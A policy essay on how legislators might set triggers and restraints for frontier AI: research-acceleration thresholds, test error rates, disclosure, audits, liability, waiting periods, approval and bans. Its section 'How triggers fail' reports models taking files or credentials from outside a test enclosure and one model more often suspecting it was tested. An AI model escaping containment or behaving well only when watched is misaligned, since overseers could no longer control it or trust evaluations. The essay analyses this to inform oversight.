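Anthropic also has a threshold for automated AI research. A developer crosses it if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if it observes or expects two years' worth of normal AI progress in one year. In the second case, automation must also be a plausible cause of much of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to speed up further. As an example of doubled progress, if computing power and algorithmic efficiency normally each grow threefold over a period, their combined effect would grow 81-fold instead of ninefold.

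In November, Anthropic reached different but compatible conclusions about whether one model and its research programme as a whole had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that in the system card for Mythos 5.2, dated November 9, Anthropic did not consider the model to have met it, "though this assessment is uncertain". In a share prospectus filed the next day, Anthropic announced that the company had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models.

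Mowshowitz thinks the threshold already applied to Mythos 5.2. Anthropic estimated the acceleration at 1.88 times, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.62 to 2.28, and 32 out of 100 repeated analyses gave 2 or more. This result would not trigger a law based on the best estimate, but it would trigger one that applied whenever a developer could not rule out a doubling. A statute with a numeric trigger has to specify which rule applies, or the developer will choose after seeing the number.

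Anthropic was right to include expected progress in the trigger. Benchmarks measure finished models, so by the time scores show an acceleration, the research behind it is already over. The company admitted in its prospectus that it had previously recognized a significant acceleration only afterwards. But a trigger based on expected progress depends on forecasts from the company whose work it would restrict.

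Crossing the threshold does not require Anthropic to stop. It plans to keep comprehensive logs of its AI development and have AI systems search them for security threats, including those from employees and AI. It also plans ambitious security research and reports that outsiders review. Some of the policy's other promises apply only when a particular model crosses the threshold, and it is unclear whether an announcement about future models triggers them.

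Another possible measure is the share of AI research that AI does. According to Infobae, Claude has led 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development work since August and takes some part in more than 90 percent. Neither figure measures how much faster the research goes. If AI did 26 percent of the work instantly and everything else took as long as before, research would go about 1.35 times as fast. The real effect could be larger, because AI also helps people with the rest, or smaller, because the work Claude leads may not be what limits progress. The share also depends on what the company counts as "leading" a task. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledges that public benchmarks can't settle the matter, so a regulator would need data from inside the company.

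OpenAI's Pachocki has proposed an industry-wide trigger. Developers would agree on a limit, based partly on pretraining loss (how badly a model predicts text), and would not go past it until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a specified milestone. They would then agree on the next limit. OpenAI's example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which people or other AI systems read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble.

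This proposal improves on most triggers by specifying what would end the restraint as well as what would start it. But the limit would not correspond to any known danger. Pachocki expects major new abilities when loss falls from its recent level of about 0.76 to between 0.68 and 0.70, but says he doesn't know what they will be. That is a reason to stop and look before going further, though someone who wants evidence of a specific harm before any restraint will find the limit arbitrary.

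An agreement also binds only the companies that join it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, supports common limits. Anthropic's chief executive has called for a slowdown, but Mowshowitz notes that the company told investors this call "does not describe our own model development or release timelines".

### False alarms and missed dangers

Even an accurate test gives mostly false alarms when dangerous models are rare. Suppose that 2 models in every 100 are dangerous, and a test catches 90 percent of the dangerous ones but also raises an alarm for 10 percent of the harmless ones. On average:

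- 2 × 0.9 = 1.8 alarms are real
- 98 × 0.1 = 9.8 alarms are false

About 84 percent of the alarms are therefore false, although the test is right nine times out of ten.

How a second test of the same quality changes the result depends on the rule for combining the two tests. The table assumes that the two tests' errors are independent.

| Rule | Dangerous models missed (out of 2) | Harmless models stopped (out of 98) | Share of alarms that are false |
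|---|---|---|---|
| Use one test | 0.20 | 9.8 | 84% |
| Act only if both tests raise an alarm | 0.38 | 1.0 | 38% |
| Act if either test raises an alarm | 0.02 | 18.6 | 90% |

Requiring both alarms before stopping a model produces nine-tenths fewer false alarms than relying on one, but lets through nearly twice as many dangerous models. Acting on either alarm stops many more harmless models but misses almost no dangerous ones. On average, it catches 0.36 more dangerous models than requiring both, and stops 17.64 more harmless ones. Acting on either alarm is therefore the better rule if missing a dangerous model does more than 49 times as much harm as stopping a harmless one.

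For catastrophic risks, that can easily be true. Suppose that stopping a harmless model costs $200 million in lost time. The break-even cost of missing a dangerous model is then $9.8 billion. If a dangerous model has a 1 percent chance of leading to Ball's $5 trillion attack, missing it costs $50 billion on average, so a regulator should act if either alarm sounds. If the chance is only 0.1 percent, the average cost is $5 billion, and the regulator should wait until both sound.

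The consequences of the trigger matter just as much. If the first alarm leads only to a second, more thorough test, a false alarm does little harm and legislators can tolerate many of them, but they should want much better evidence if it leads to a ban. The share of false alarms will also fall if dangerous models become more common. With 20 dangerous models in every 100, only 31 percent of the single test's alarms would be false.

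Anthropic has had to make a similar choice about its filters on individual requests. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company cut the model's biology blocks by about 85 percent to reduce false alarms, while still blocking areas such as virology and toxicology. For hacking requests to Fable 5.1, Anthropic kept a wider safety margin and accepted that the filters would block some harmless work. If a company gets the balance wrong, it can adjust a filter within weeks, which is faster than legislators can usually correct a statute.

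### How triggers fail

The false-alarm calculation assumes that a model behaves the same way in a test as it does elsewhere, which is increasingly doubtful. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes a test in which Anthropic put models in a deliberately weak enclosure and gave them tasks that most could complete only by escaping. Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the enclosure in 39 percent of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21 percent and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1 percent. But Mythos 5.2 also suspected that it was in a test more often than any other recent Claude model. The lower escape rate alone therefore doesn't show whether it became safer or just better at recognising tests and behaving well in them.

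A second test has the same weakness. If a model recognises both tests, their errors are no longer independent, so passing the second adds little evidence. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. Pachocki expects the problem to get worse. Regulators can partly compensate by also using evidence from a model's ordinary work, such as monitoring logs, because the model has less reason to suspect a test there.

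Developers also judge their own risk assessments. Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the employee responsible for the policy make the final decision on whether an assessment is adequate. The board and an oversight trust must also approve it if the company's case relies heavily on the risks that other developers' models already pose. The trust can ask for an outside review at any time. Such a review is compulsory only when a report covers a model past the AI research threshold and leaves out so much that readers can't properly assess the risk.

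Anthropic's August report shows why outside review matters. In the public version, the company put the acceleration in its research at less than a factor of 2. Zinner reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the figures in the private version. "Less than 2" was accurate, but few readers would have guessed that the figure was so close to 2. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR as saying that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". Most of the relevant researchers at METR still leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by mid-July, so the public report misled readers about how close the call was but did not hide a breach.

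A developer can also move a threshold as its models approach it. Anthropic changed its AI research threshold in April 2026 and again in July, and its novel-weapons threshold in May. The July change settled a real ambiguity by specifying that the threshold would not be crossed if AI tools greatly sped up research but other factors slowed it enough to keep the overall pace constant. Anthropic explained that it wanted to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, which a constant pace would not indicate. This reason is sensible, and the company announced four months later that it had met the revised threshold. But a company that wanted to avoid its own trigger could offer equally sensible reasons. A law could let developers improve their thresholds but keep the old version in force for any model already in training.

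Secrecy makes all these failures harder to detect. METR says Anthropic's redactions kept it from discussing forecasts for future models, among other things, so the public knows that Anthropic expects to double its pace but can't examine why. The prospectus doesn't identify the future models or give a date. Some secrecy is necessary, since developers could train their models on published test questions, and a detailed biology test might help an attacker. The case for hiding the pass mark is much weaker. If a government keeps both the test and the pass mark secret, as it could with the classified benchmarks in the June 2026 executive order on AI, a developer can't tell how close it is to the trigger, and the public can't tell whether officials apply it equally to every company. If publishing the pass mark would be dangerous, officials could record it before testing and let independent reviewers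 with security clearance check afterwards that nobody changed it.

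## Choosing how strong the restraint should be

A trigger can lead to anything from a report filed with a state office to a permanent ban on more capable systems. A sensible test of proportion is whether an exception to light-touch governance is the least restrictive measure that would reduce the named risk. Even a mild measure fails this test if it doesn't reduce that risk. Publishing a safety plan, for example, takes little effort but won't stop a terrorist who already has the model.

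### Disclosure and incident reporting

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. They must also send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks they see in using their models internally. New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from January 2027 but allows only 72 hours for an incident report, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). New York will also require large developers to register with a new state office. It can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, while California's maximum is $1 million per violation.

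These are small sums for the companies concerned. A developer with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in $3 million about every half-hour. The fine alone would hardly deter such a company if it stood to lose $200 million by delaying a release, and bad publicity is probably a stronger deterrent.

John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a free-market think tank, calls mandated transparency the right starting point in AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), because AI changes faster than prescriptive rules can. A law requiring particular tests might be obsolete within a year, whereas a duty to publish lets each company choose its methods and then holds it to its commitments. Disclosure also helps markets work, since business customers, insurers and investors can compare companies and take their money elsewhere. That pressure is weaker for catastrophes than for ordinary defects,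 because most people who would die in an AI-enabled pandemic are not the company's customers.

Disclosure can also give legislators the evidence they would need for stronger rules. In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) describe a dilemma in which acting early may entrench bad policy and acting late may leave society exposed. They see SB 53 as a partial way out because it lets companies manage risks as they think best but requires them to disclose the evidence behind their choices.

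But the companies write the plans themselves. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic wrote one framework to comply with SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy alongside it, so the document California can enforce does not have to include everything the company promises in public. A developer can also weaken its framework, provided it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days.

Incident reporting is weak in a different way, because companies can doubt whether the duty applies. OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages, although the EU's AI Act already contained a reporting duty. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (2026) suggests that uncertainty about the duty's scope may be part of the reason. A short list of reportable events would help more here than a larger fine.

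Leading companies mostly accept disclosure. OpenAI has endorsed the laws of California, New York and Illinois as the basis for a de facto national standard, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. It has commercial reasons for the endorsement, since it already publishes safety documents and would rather follow one set of rules than fifty.

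### Audits

Illinois's SB 315 requires annual independent audits, which California and New York do not. The audits begin in 2028, according to Tam's *United States*, a summary for businesses. An auditor could discover that a company had skipped a test it promised to run, or had left a model's weights on a poorly protected server. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, SB 315 also requires large developers to maintain an anonymous channel for employees' concerns, update the person who raised a concern every month, and give directors a summary every quarter. The channel is useful because employees often know about problems that auditors aren't shown.

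These are compliance audits. A company with a weak safety plan could pass every year, so an audit is most useful when someone outside the company has judged the plan adequate.

The auditors also need to be independent. Companies usually choose and contract with their own evaluators, a conflict of interest that a California legislator raises in Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks that sold mortgage bonds similarly paid the agencies that rated them. California responded in September 2026 with two laws, which Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026) describes. The laws do not require anyone to get an audit, but auditors who check compliance with the state's AI laws will have to register and may not review their own earlier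 work or take on an audit where a financial interest would likely impair their objectivity.

Most estimates of compliance costs come from people with a stake in the answer. Winter and Bullock, who estimated the burden of one federal reporting rule at an email every few months, support reporting duties. Anthropic warned in its share prospectus that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors, according to the newsletter Tech Trenches. Companies write such warnings partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so they tend to include every danger they can think of. Neither source gives an estimate of what an audit would cost.

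METR's assessment of Anthropic, published in November, took the equivalent of two and a half people working for eleven weeks. If each person costs $400,000 a year, the labour cost a little over $200,000. A full safety audit would cover many more questions and take up the company's own staff time, so suppose it costs ten times as much. Auditing five companies would then cost about $10 million a year, and the audits would pay for themselves if they cut the annual chance of Ball's $5 trillion attack by one in 500,000. This rough calculation leaves out any delay to products, which could easily cost more than the audit.

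### Private oversight bodies

A private oversight body would go further than an auditor, because it could also help decide what counts as safe. Ball wants such bodies to stand between the government and the leading developers. In Hyperdimensional, he uses the economist Tyler Cowen's phrase "sustainable methods of perpetual interference" for arrangements that give governments some control but not too much. Ball developed this view at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, and has since joined OpenAI, one of the companies such bodies would oversee.

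The idea has a longer academic history. *Regulatory Markets*, by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic's Jack Clark, proposes that governments set the outcomes they want and license private regulators to achieve them. Companies would have to buy oversight from one of these regulators, which would compete to find cheaper and better methods. Governments often lack the technical skill to regulate AI, and industry bodies lack democratic authority, so the proposal is meant to combine private expertise with public goals.

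They might compete to be lenient as well. Suppose there are five verifiers, each with an independent 20 percent chance of wrongly passing an unsafe model. If the government assigns one, the model has a 20 percent chance of getting through. If the company can try all five and use whichever result it likes, the chance is

1 − 0.8⁵ = 0.67, or 67 percent.

The *Frontier AI Framework* (2026) from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes that the government set binding standards, accredit the verifiers and, in the final phase, assign one verifier to each type of risk. This would remove the incentive to shop around, but it would also give officials more of the control that Ball wants to keep from them.

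California has chosen a milder, voluntary version. It will give credentials to "independent verification organizations", and a developer that passes one of their audits may be able to reduce its liability for harm. This gives companies a reason to take part, but careful companies are the most likely to volunteer, and a careless one that finds a lenient verifier could have less reason than before to worry about lawsuits.

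### Strict liability

Under ordinary negligence law, a victim must show that a company failed to take reasonable care. Strict liability makes the company pay for the harm it causes even if it was careful. Strict liability forbids nothing in advance, but one large claim could bankrupt a developer, so it is hard to say whether it is a stronger restraint than measures that impose small, certain costs.

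The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for tighter control of advanced AI, has written a model bill, which it summarises in *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026). The bill would apply when a frontier model causes any of the following, in one event or over any 12-month period:

- at least 100 deaths
- at least 500 serious injuries
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure
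- at least $1 billion in property damage

If several frontier developers had contributed to the model, a victim could recover the full amount from any of them. A company that published a model's weights would remain liable for five years for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes caused by modified versions. Developers could not use contracts to shift the cost onto their customers, and victims could bring class actions.

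The bill's 12-month period covers harm that accumulates through many small cases, which SB 53's single-incident rule may exclude. But the bill applies only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. According to Kaplan, most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 used fewer, so the company could owe nothing under the bill for a disaster that one of them caused.

The bill makes it easier to win a case, but it can't make a bankrupt company pay, so it adds little incentive to prevent losses beyond what the company is worth. A start-up worth $2 billion reaches that limit much sooner than Anthropic does. Compulsory insurance would help, and it would give insurers a reason to inspect the companies they covered, but the institute's summary doesn't list an insurance requirement. American nuclear operators must carry insurance and contribute to a shared fund, which together provide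 roughly $16 billion for an accident, enough to cover about 0.3 percent of the losses from Ball's imagined attack.

Users would probably lose some open-weight models, since few companies would accept five years of liability for modifications they do not control. Such a law would most burden developers who give their models away, because those models bring in little money for insurance.

Supporters of liability disagree about its form. Congressman Ro Khanna wants criminal penalties as well, according to The Tribune's *It doesn't go nearly far enough* (2026). Prison could deter an executive whose company was already certain to go bankrupt. Amodei wants companies to pay when they fail to take reasonable care, which is a fault-based standard. Mowshowitz quotes him as saying that obeying an AI law should not protect a company from lawsuits, but that liability alone is not enough to ensure safety.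 Ball dislikes juries second-guessing how engineers design software. Strict liability partly meets that objection, because the jury would not have to judge the design, though it would still have to decide whether the model caused the harm.

### Embedded evaluators and waiting periods

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes stronger federal rules for companies at or near the frontier but rejects a pause. According to *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (Mynavi News, 2026), companies would have to assess risks when they start training a frontier model, when they begin using it internally, and before they release it. The rules would also require independent evaluators inside each company and a wait of about 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model could help improve its successor. The responsible agency could extend the wait.

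Embedded evaluators would have access similar to an employee's. Unlike an auditor who arrives once a year, they could watch a training run in progress, check whether engineers follow the safety rules and report incidents. Amodei calls this checking at the level of "nuts and bolts" in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Embedded evaluation is well suited to loss of control, which could happen inside a company long before any release.

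Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised such access. Mowshowitz doubts that either has fully delivered it, because the companies want to protect trade secrets and find it expensive and annoying. A law could compel access and punish evaluators who leaked secrets. It would also need to give evaluators someone outside the company to report to, since they have little power if they can only complain to the company.

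The waiting period is meant to slow recursive self-improvement. Anthropic is trying a shorter version. For 14 days after training ends, it will not use a new frontier model for research on more capable successors, though it can still use the model for safety and security research. The company also delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei says in The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* that the delay freed staff for security work and helped the company fix more than 18,000 security issues. If the count is accurate, a short delay can bring real benefits, although many of the issues may have been minor.

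Outsiders can't check most of this. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date, and that the company decides for itself which work counts as safety research. Safety research can be hard to separate from other work, because a tool that finds errors in a model's reasoning makes the model easier to monitor but may also help engineers build a better one. A company could also delay the start of the 14 days by continuing to train a model that was already good enough to use.

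Embedded evaluators could solve part of this problem by logging every research project that used the new model and examining a random sample. A statute would have to start the waiting period at a point evaluators can observe, such as when an unfinished version first beats the company's current best model on an agreed test. Without evaluators, a legal wait of 60 days would be little better than the voluntary one.

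The wait might gain less time than it seems to. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project to estimate how much a wait would delay artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far more capable than people. In their forecast, a 14-day wait at each generation delayed ASI by 37 days, and a 60-day wait delayed it by 126 days. The effect is small because researchers can keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Amodei had hoped that slowing down might gain a year or two. If the delay kept growing at the same rate, a one-year delay would require a wait of about six months per generation.

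These figures are only as reliable as the forecasting model, and they do not measure the wait's second purpose, which is to give people time to study a new system before they rely on it. Sixty days could be enough to find a serious fault.

The wait would mainly affect developers by slowing their research, since they could still sell the new model in the meantime. Users would get later improvements more slowly. If superintelligence would eventually save 50,000 lives a year, a delay of 126 days would mean about 17,000 deaths that it could have prevented. Tech Trenches also argues that a large company can afford evaluators and waiting periods much more easily than a challenger can. That is a good reason to be suspicious when a leading company proposes these requirements, but the waiting rule would restrict the leaders most, because they have the strongest models to speed up their research.

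### Approval before release

Under an approval regime, a developer could not release a model until a regulator had agreed. After Anthropic announced Mythos, some officials in the Trump administration favoured something like the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) approval of medicines, according to AEI's *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*. Drug approval is an appealing precedent because it can stop dangerous products from being sold before they kill people, but it depends on conditions that AI meets only in part.

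| Condition that helps drug approval work | Does frontier AI meet it? |
|---|---|
| The product stays the same after approval | Rarely, because developers update models and users connect them to new tools |
| It has a stated use, so testers know what to measure | Only for narrow questions, such as whether a model helps people make a pathogen |
| Trials on a few thousand people predict what will happen to millions | Partly for ordinary errors, but poorly for attackers, who search for the one request that works |
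| The danger to the public begins when the product leaves the company | Often for misuse, but not for loss of control during training or internal use |
| The regulator can withdraw a bad product | Yes if the model stays on the company's computers, no if the company has published its weights |

Rare disasters are especially hard to rule out by testing. If 3,000 patients take a drug and none dies, the regulator can be 95 percent confident that the risk of death is below about one in 1,000. That may be good enough for a drug that treats a deadly disease. But for a model with hundreds of millions of users, a one in 1,000 chance that a given user could cause a catastrophe would be far too high.

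Approval also takes time. The FDA aims to decide on a standard application for a new drug in about ten months. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026 and Fable 5.2 in November, so a review of the first model that took that long would have been unfinished when its replacement was ready. An AI regulator could work faster, but only if it hired experts whom companies pay far more than governments usually do.

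In his opinion article *No to Laissez-Faire on AI, Yes to a Light Touch*, Ball argues that no single licensing body could understand all the risks of a general-purpose technology, and that AI companies and their opponents would both put political pressure on such a body. In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, Guha, Lawrence and colleagues warn that lawyers sometimes propose rules that may be technically impossible. Requiring a general certificate that a model is safe would be one such rule, at least with present methods.

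A power to block specific models avoids some of these difficulties. The developer can go ahead unless the regulator finds a specified danger and acts, whereas under an approval system a model stays off the market if the regulator does nothing. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Amodei called for mandatory testing for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. In his November essay, he proposed letting authorities block internal training and use as well as public release, if the risk is unacceptable and they follow a clear procedure.

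Much depends on who makes the final decision. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* describes an Anthropic proposal that would require the Commerce Department to ask a federal court to block a model. This would protect developers from arbitrary decisions by officials, but the court might take weeks to rule, and a company could publish the weights in the meantime. Americans for Responsible Innovation would let the government issue an emergency order first and have a judge review it promptly. For open-weight releases, letting the government act first is better because nobody can recall weights once they are published.

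Giving the government the power to block a model makes sense for misuse if it can test for the dangerous ability and the model is clearly ahead of what anyone can already download. If an equivalent is freely available, blocking one more model mostly hurts its legitimate users.

### Pauses and bans

A pause stops some kind of AI development until a set date or until developers meet a condition, while a ban has no planned end. Khanna wants to stop AI systems from recursively improving themselves. Congressman Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders would permanently outlaw superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Casar describes this as AI too powerful for humans to control.

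These measures address loss of control most directly, because evaluators and liability rules will not help much after someone has built a superintelligent system that people can't control. But a ban on future systems would do nothing about criminals who use existing ones, and it would mean giving up whatever medicines and other benefits the future systems might produce.

The ban is also hard to define. Nobody can yet measure in advance whether people will be able to control a given system, so regulators would have to use an imperfect proxy such as compute. OpenAI said in November that it would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it, and asked other leading developers to make the same commitment. Tech Trenches notes that the statement contained no numeric threshold, timeline or enforcement body. Developers can easily support a commitment this vague because it does not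 yet require them to stop anything.

Enforcement would require governments to know who has large numbers of advanced chips and what they are doing with them. In R Street Institute's *The Sanders-Casar “Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act” is AI Authoritarianism* (2026), Thierer and Nicholas Thielman object that the bill envisions comprehensive government control over AI and advanced computation, and they call some of its measures among the most radical in any American bill. Extinction would be a more radical outcome, as supporters could reply, but that does not show that the controls would work, especially if other countries continued development.

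Amodei thinks a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because he believes companies can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Mowshowitz replies that Amodei doesn't explain why he believes safe development is possible, or how he would find out that he was wrong. He also thinks the American lead over China leaves more room for caution than Amodei allows. The objection about China would be much weaker if both countries agreed to stop and each could check that the other had done so. The main remaining disagreement would then be whether Amodei's confidence in safe development is justified.

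### Applying the test of proportion

The least restrictive useful measure depends on the risk, so a legislature that worries about several risks will need several measures. For each risk, the table lists a suggested starting point and the evidence that would justify a stricter measure.

| Named risk | Least restrictive measure likely to help | Evidence for a stricter measure | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
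| Companies hide dangerous incidents | Mandatory reporting of listed events | Outsiders discover serious incidents that companies did not report | Audits and embedded evaluators |
| A company ignores its own safety plan | Annual audits | Auditors pass companies that later prove to have broken their plans | Verifiers that the government assigns |
| A new model helps outsiders attack computers or make pathogens | Testing before release, with early access for defenders | A controlled trial shows a large effect, and safeguards fail against realistic attackers | A power to block release |
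| A developer loses control of a model during internal use | Embedded evaluators and reports of escapes | Models keep escaping under normal safeguards, or resist shutdown | Limits on internal use until the developer can contain them |
| AI research accelerates faster than safety testing | Confidential reports on the pace of research | Several companies confirm the acceleration, and evaluators cannot finish testing one model before its successor arrives | A verified waiting period, then a pause if testing still falls behind |

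*23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, offers criteria that work well as a check on these choices. Under these criteria, measures should target only activities that could lead to serious and irreversible harm, and should cost little or bring clear benefits even if the feared risk proves unlikely. They also shouldn't put more cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage, or create an agency that someone could easily misuse. Incident reporting meets these criteria easily. A voluntary waiting period puts cautious companies at a disadvantage, because only the companies that observe it slow down, and a general licensing agency could well be easy to misuse.

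Supporters of strong restraint can object that tightening restraint one step at a time is just trial and error again. If the first clear proof that audits were inadequate is an engineered pandemic, the next step comes too late. The objection is sound if legislators wait for a measure to fail in practice, but weaker if they act on near misses, controlled trials and repeated escapes from test environments, which can all give warning before a catastrophe.

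A legislature also does not have to try every milder measure first. If a trial showed that a new model let most biology graduates make a dangerous virus, a law that required only a published report would be too weak for the risk. The regulator should block the release immediately, which it could do only if the legislature had already given it the power and the staff.

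## Whether exceptions expand, and how to limit them

Many opponents of an exception worry that a regulator would get the power and staff to block a release before it needs them. They may accept the first law, but they think a narrow exception makes broader control more likely, because other people, perhaps with other aims, will then find it easier to license ordinary models, restrict open-weight ones or punish a company they dislike.

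The legal scholar Eugene Volokh (2003), in *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope*, defines a slippery slope as any situation in which a decision you find appealing materially raises the chance that others will later make a decision you oppose. On his view, the risk depends on whether later voters, judges and legislators are likely to stop at the line between, say, an incident report and a licence. Supporters of an exception often reply that anyone can tell the two apart, but Volokh thinks this does not address that risk.

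Suppose a reporting law brings net benefits of $2 billion a year, and strict licensing would cost the economy $300 billion a year with no benefit. The reporting law's expected costs exceed its benefits if it raises the chance of strict licensing by more than 2 ÷ 300, or about two-thirds of a percentage point. If it lowers that chance, as Dean Ball believes, that is another reason to pass it. Nobody can measure such a small change in political odds, so it is more useful to ask how a reporting law would expand into strict licensing.

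### How one rule leads to another

A first step can make the next one cheaper. In Volokh's example, a city considers street cameras. Twenty percent of voters want no cameras, 20 percent want cameras without face recognition or permanent recordings, and 60 percent want the full system. But 30 percent of each of the last two groups think cameras cost too much, so the full system would get 42 percent of the vote, while basic cameras get 56 percent and win. Once the city has paid for the cameras, cost is no longer an objection, and face recognition passes with 60 percent. Nobody has changed their mind, but the people who wanted only basic cameras have helped bring about the full system, the outcome they least wanted.

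A law on AI incidents could work similarly. It would give the government a list of companies that train large models, a secure way to receive their test results, and staff who understand those results. These would make licensing easier to introduce. But the incident law needs them too, so legislators can't prevent its expansion into licensing by withholding them from the regulator.

Laws also change attitudes. Many people assume that if a law exists, the reasons for it are sound. Volokh expects this most in fields that seem complex enough to leave to experts, as AI does. People also tend to remember a law's general purpose and forget its limits. They might remember a duty to assess the risk of biological weapons as a principle that AI companies must justify their products to the state.

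New rules create interest groups too, such as agency staff and auditors whose jobs depend on the rules. A rule can also shrink the group that would have resisted the next one. Volokh imagines a town where half the voters own guns, and where 80 percent of owners and 25 percent of other voters oppose a handgun ban. The ban fails, with 52.5 percent against it. If a costly training requirement then reduces ownership to 40 percent of voters, and the same share of each group opposes the ban, it passes with 53 percent. If strict liability drove out most open-weight developers, it could likewise remove the people most likely to fight the next restriction.

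An exception may expand unnoticed if each step is small. A legislature that halved its compute threshold every year for five years would cut it from 10^26 operations to about 3 × 10^24, and no single vote would attract much attention. Some of those cuts might only keep up with more efficient algorithms, though, so wider coverage doesn't always mean that an exception has become too broad.

An exception can also grow without a new law. Officials can read a vague term broadly, and an agency with delegated power may be able to extend the exception to new risks or developers. Large companies may encourage this if the rules hurt smaller rivals more than them. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, Ball warned that anti-competitive moves presented as safety measures would undermine the case for companies to coordinate on a slowdown. His example was Anthropic, a competitor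 of OpenAI, which he was about to join.

### Whether refusing a narrow rule is safer

Kapoor and Narayanan's version of the objection is about enforcement. They expect a government that tries to keep dangerous abilities from the public to end up licensing new models and restricting open-weight ones, because capable models are easy to get. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, their May 2026 essay for AI as Normal Technology, they ask supporters of strong intervention to say in advance whether they would accept government approval of every release, or limits on AI researchers moving between countries. If supporters can't say where they would stop, Kapoor and Narayanan think it reasonable to expect the supporters' demands to keep growing.

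Volokh describes voters who would rather have no law at all but, once there is one, would rather see it strictly enforced than widely ignored. If they hold the balance of power, a weakly enforced law can lead to a harsh one that would have failed if proposed at the outset.

This argument is strong against a law that tries to keep an ability from everyone, but much weaker against a duty to report escapes from test environments, because downloading a foreign model does not defeat that duty.

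Ball expects the state to get involved in AI with or without a narrow law. He replies in Hyperdimensional that libertarians who deny the catastrophic risks gain, at best, a little time before the national security agencies act on their own terms. Volokh's analysis allows for this, since blocking a modest measure can make a drastic one more likely if the public is angry about inaction. In his interview with The Cognitive Revolution, Ball complained that officials had imposed worldwide export controls on frontier models with about 90 minutes' notice. Those controls did not depend on an earlier narrow law on catastrophic AI risk.

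### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

Both sides cite the dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War. In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic that it wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27, 2026, to agree. Otherwise he would designate it a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide its services without the restrictions. He was threatening to treat Anthropic either as a danger to national security or as essential to it.

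Hegseth chose to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. It was the first such designation of an American company, according to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026). Because he relied on two statutes, Anthropic had to challenge the designation in different courts, which disagreed.

In August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. She found that the government's entire rationale was in a four-page memorandum written after two of the three actions it was supposed to justify. In September, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under the second statute.

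That statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, defines a supply chain risk by listing acts: sabotage, maliciously introducing an unwanted function, extracting data, or otherwise manipulating a system. Anthropic argued that the list required hostile intent. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains that the majority gave "manipulate" a neutral dictionary meaning, to skilfully arrange, operate or control, so Anthropic's actions mattered regardless of its intent. CCIA, a technology trade association, had filed a brief supporting Anthropic.

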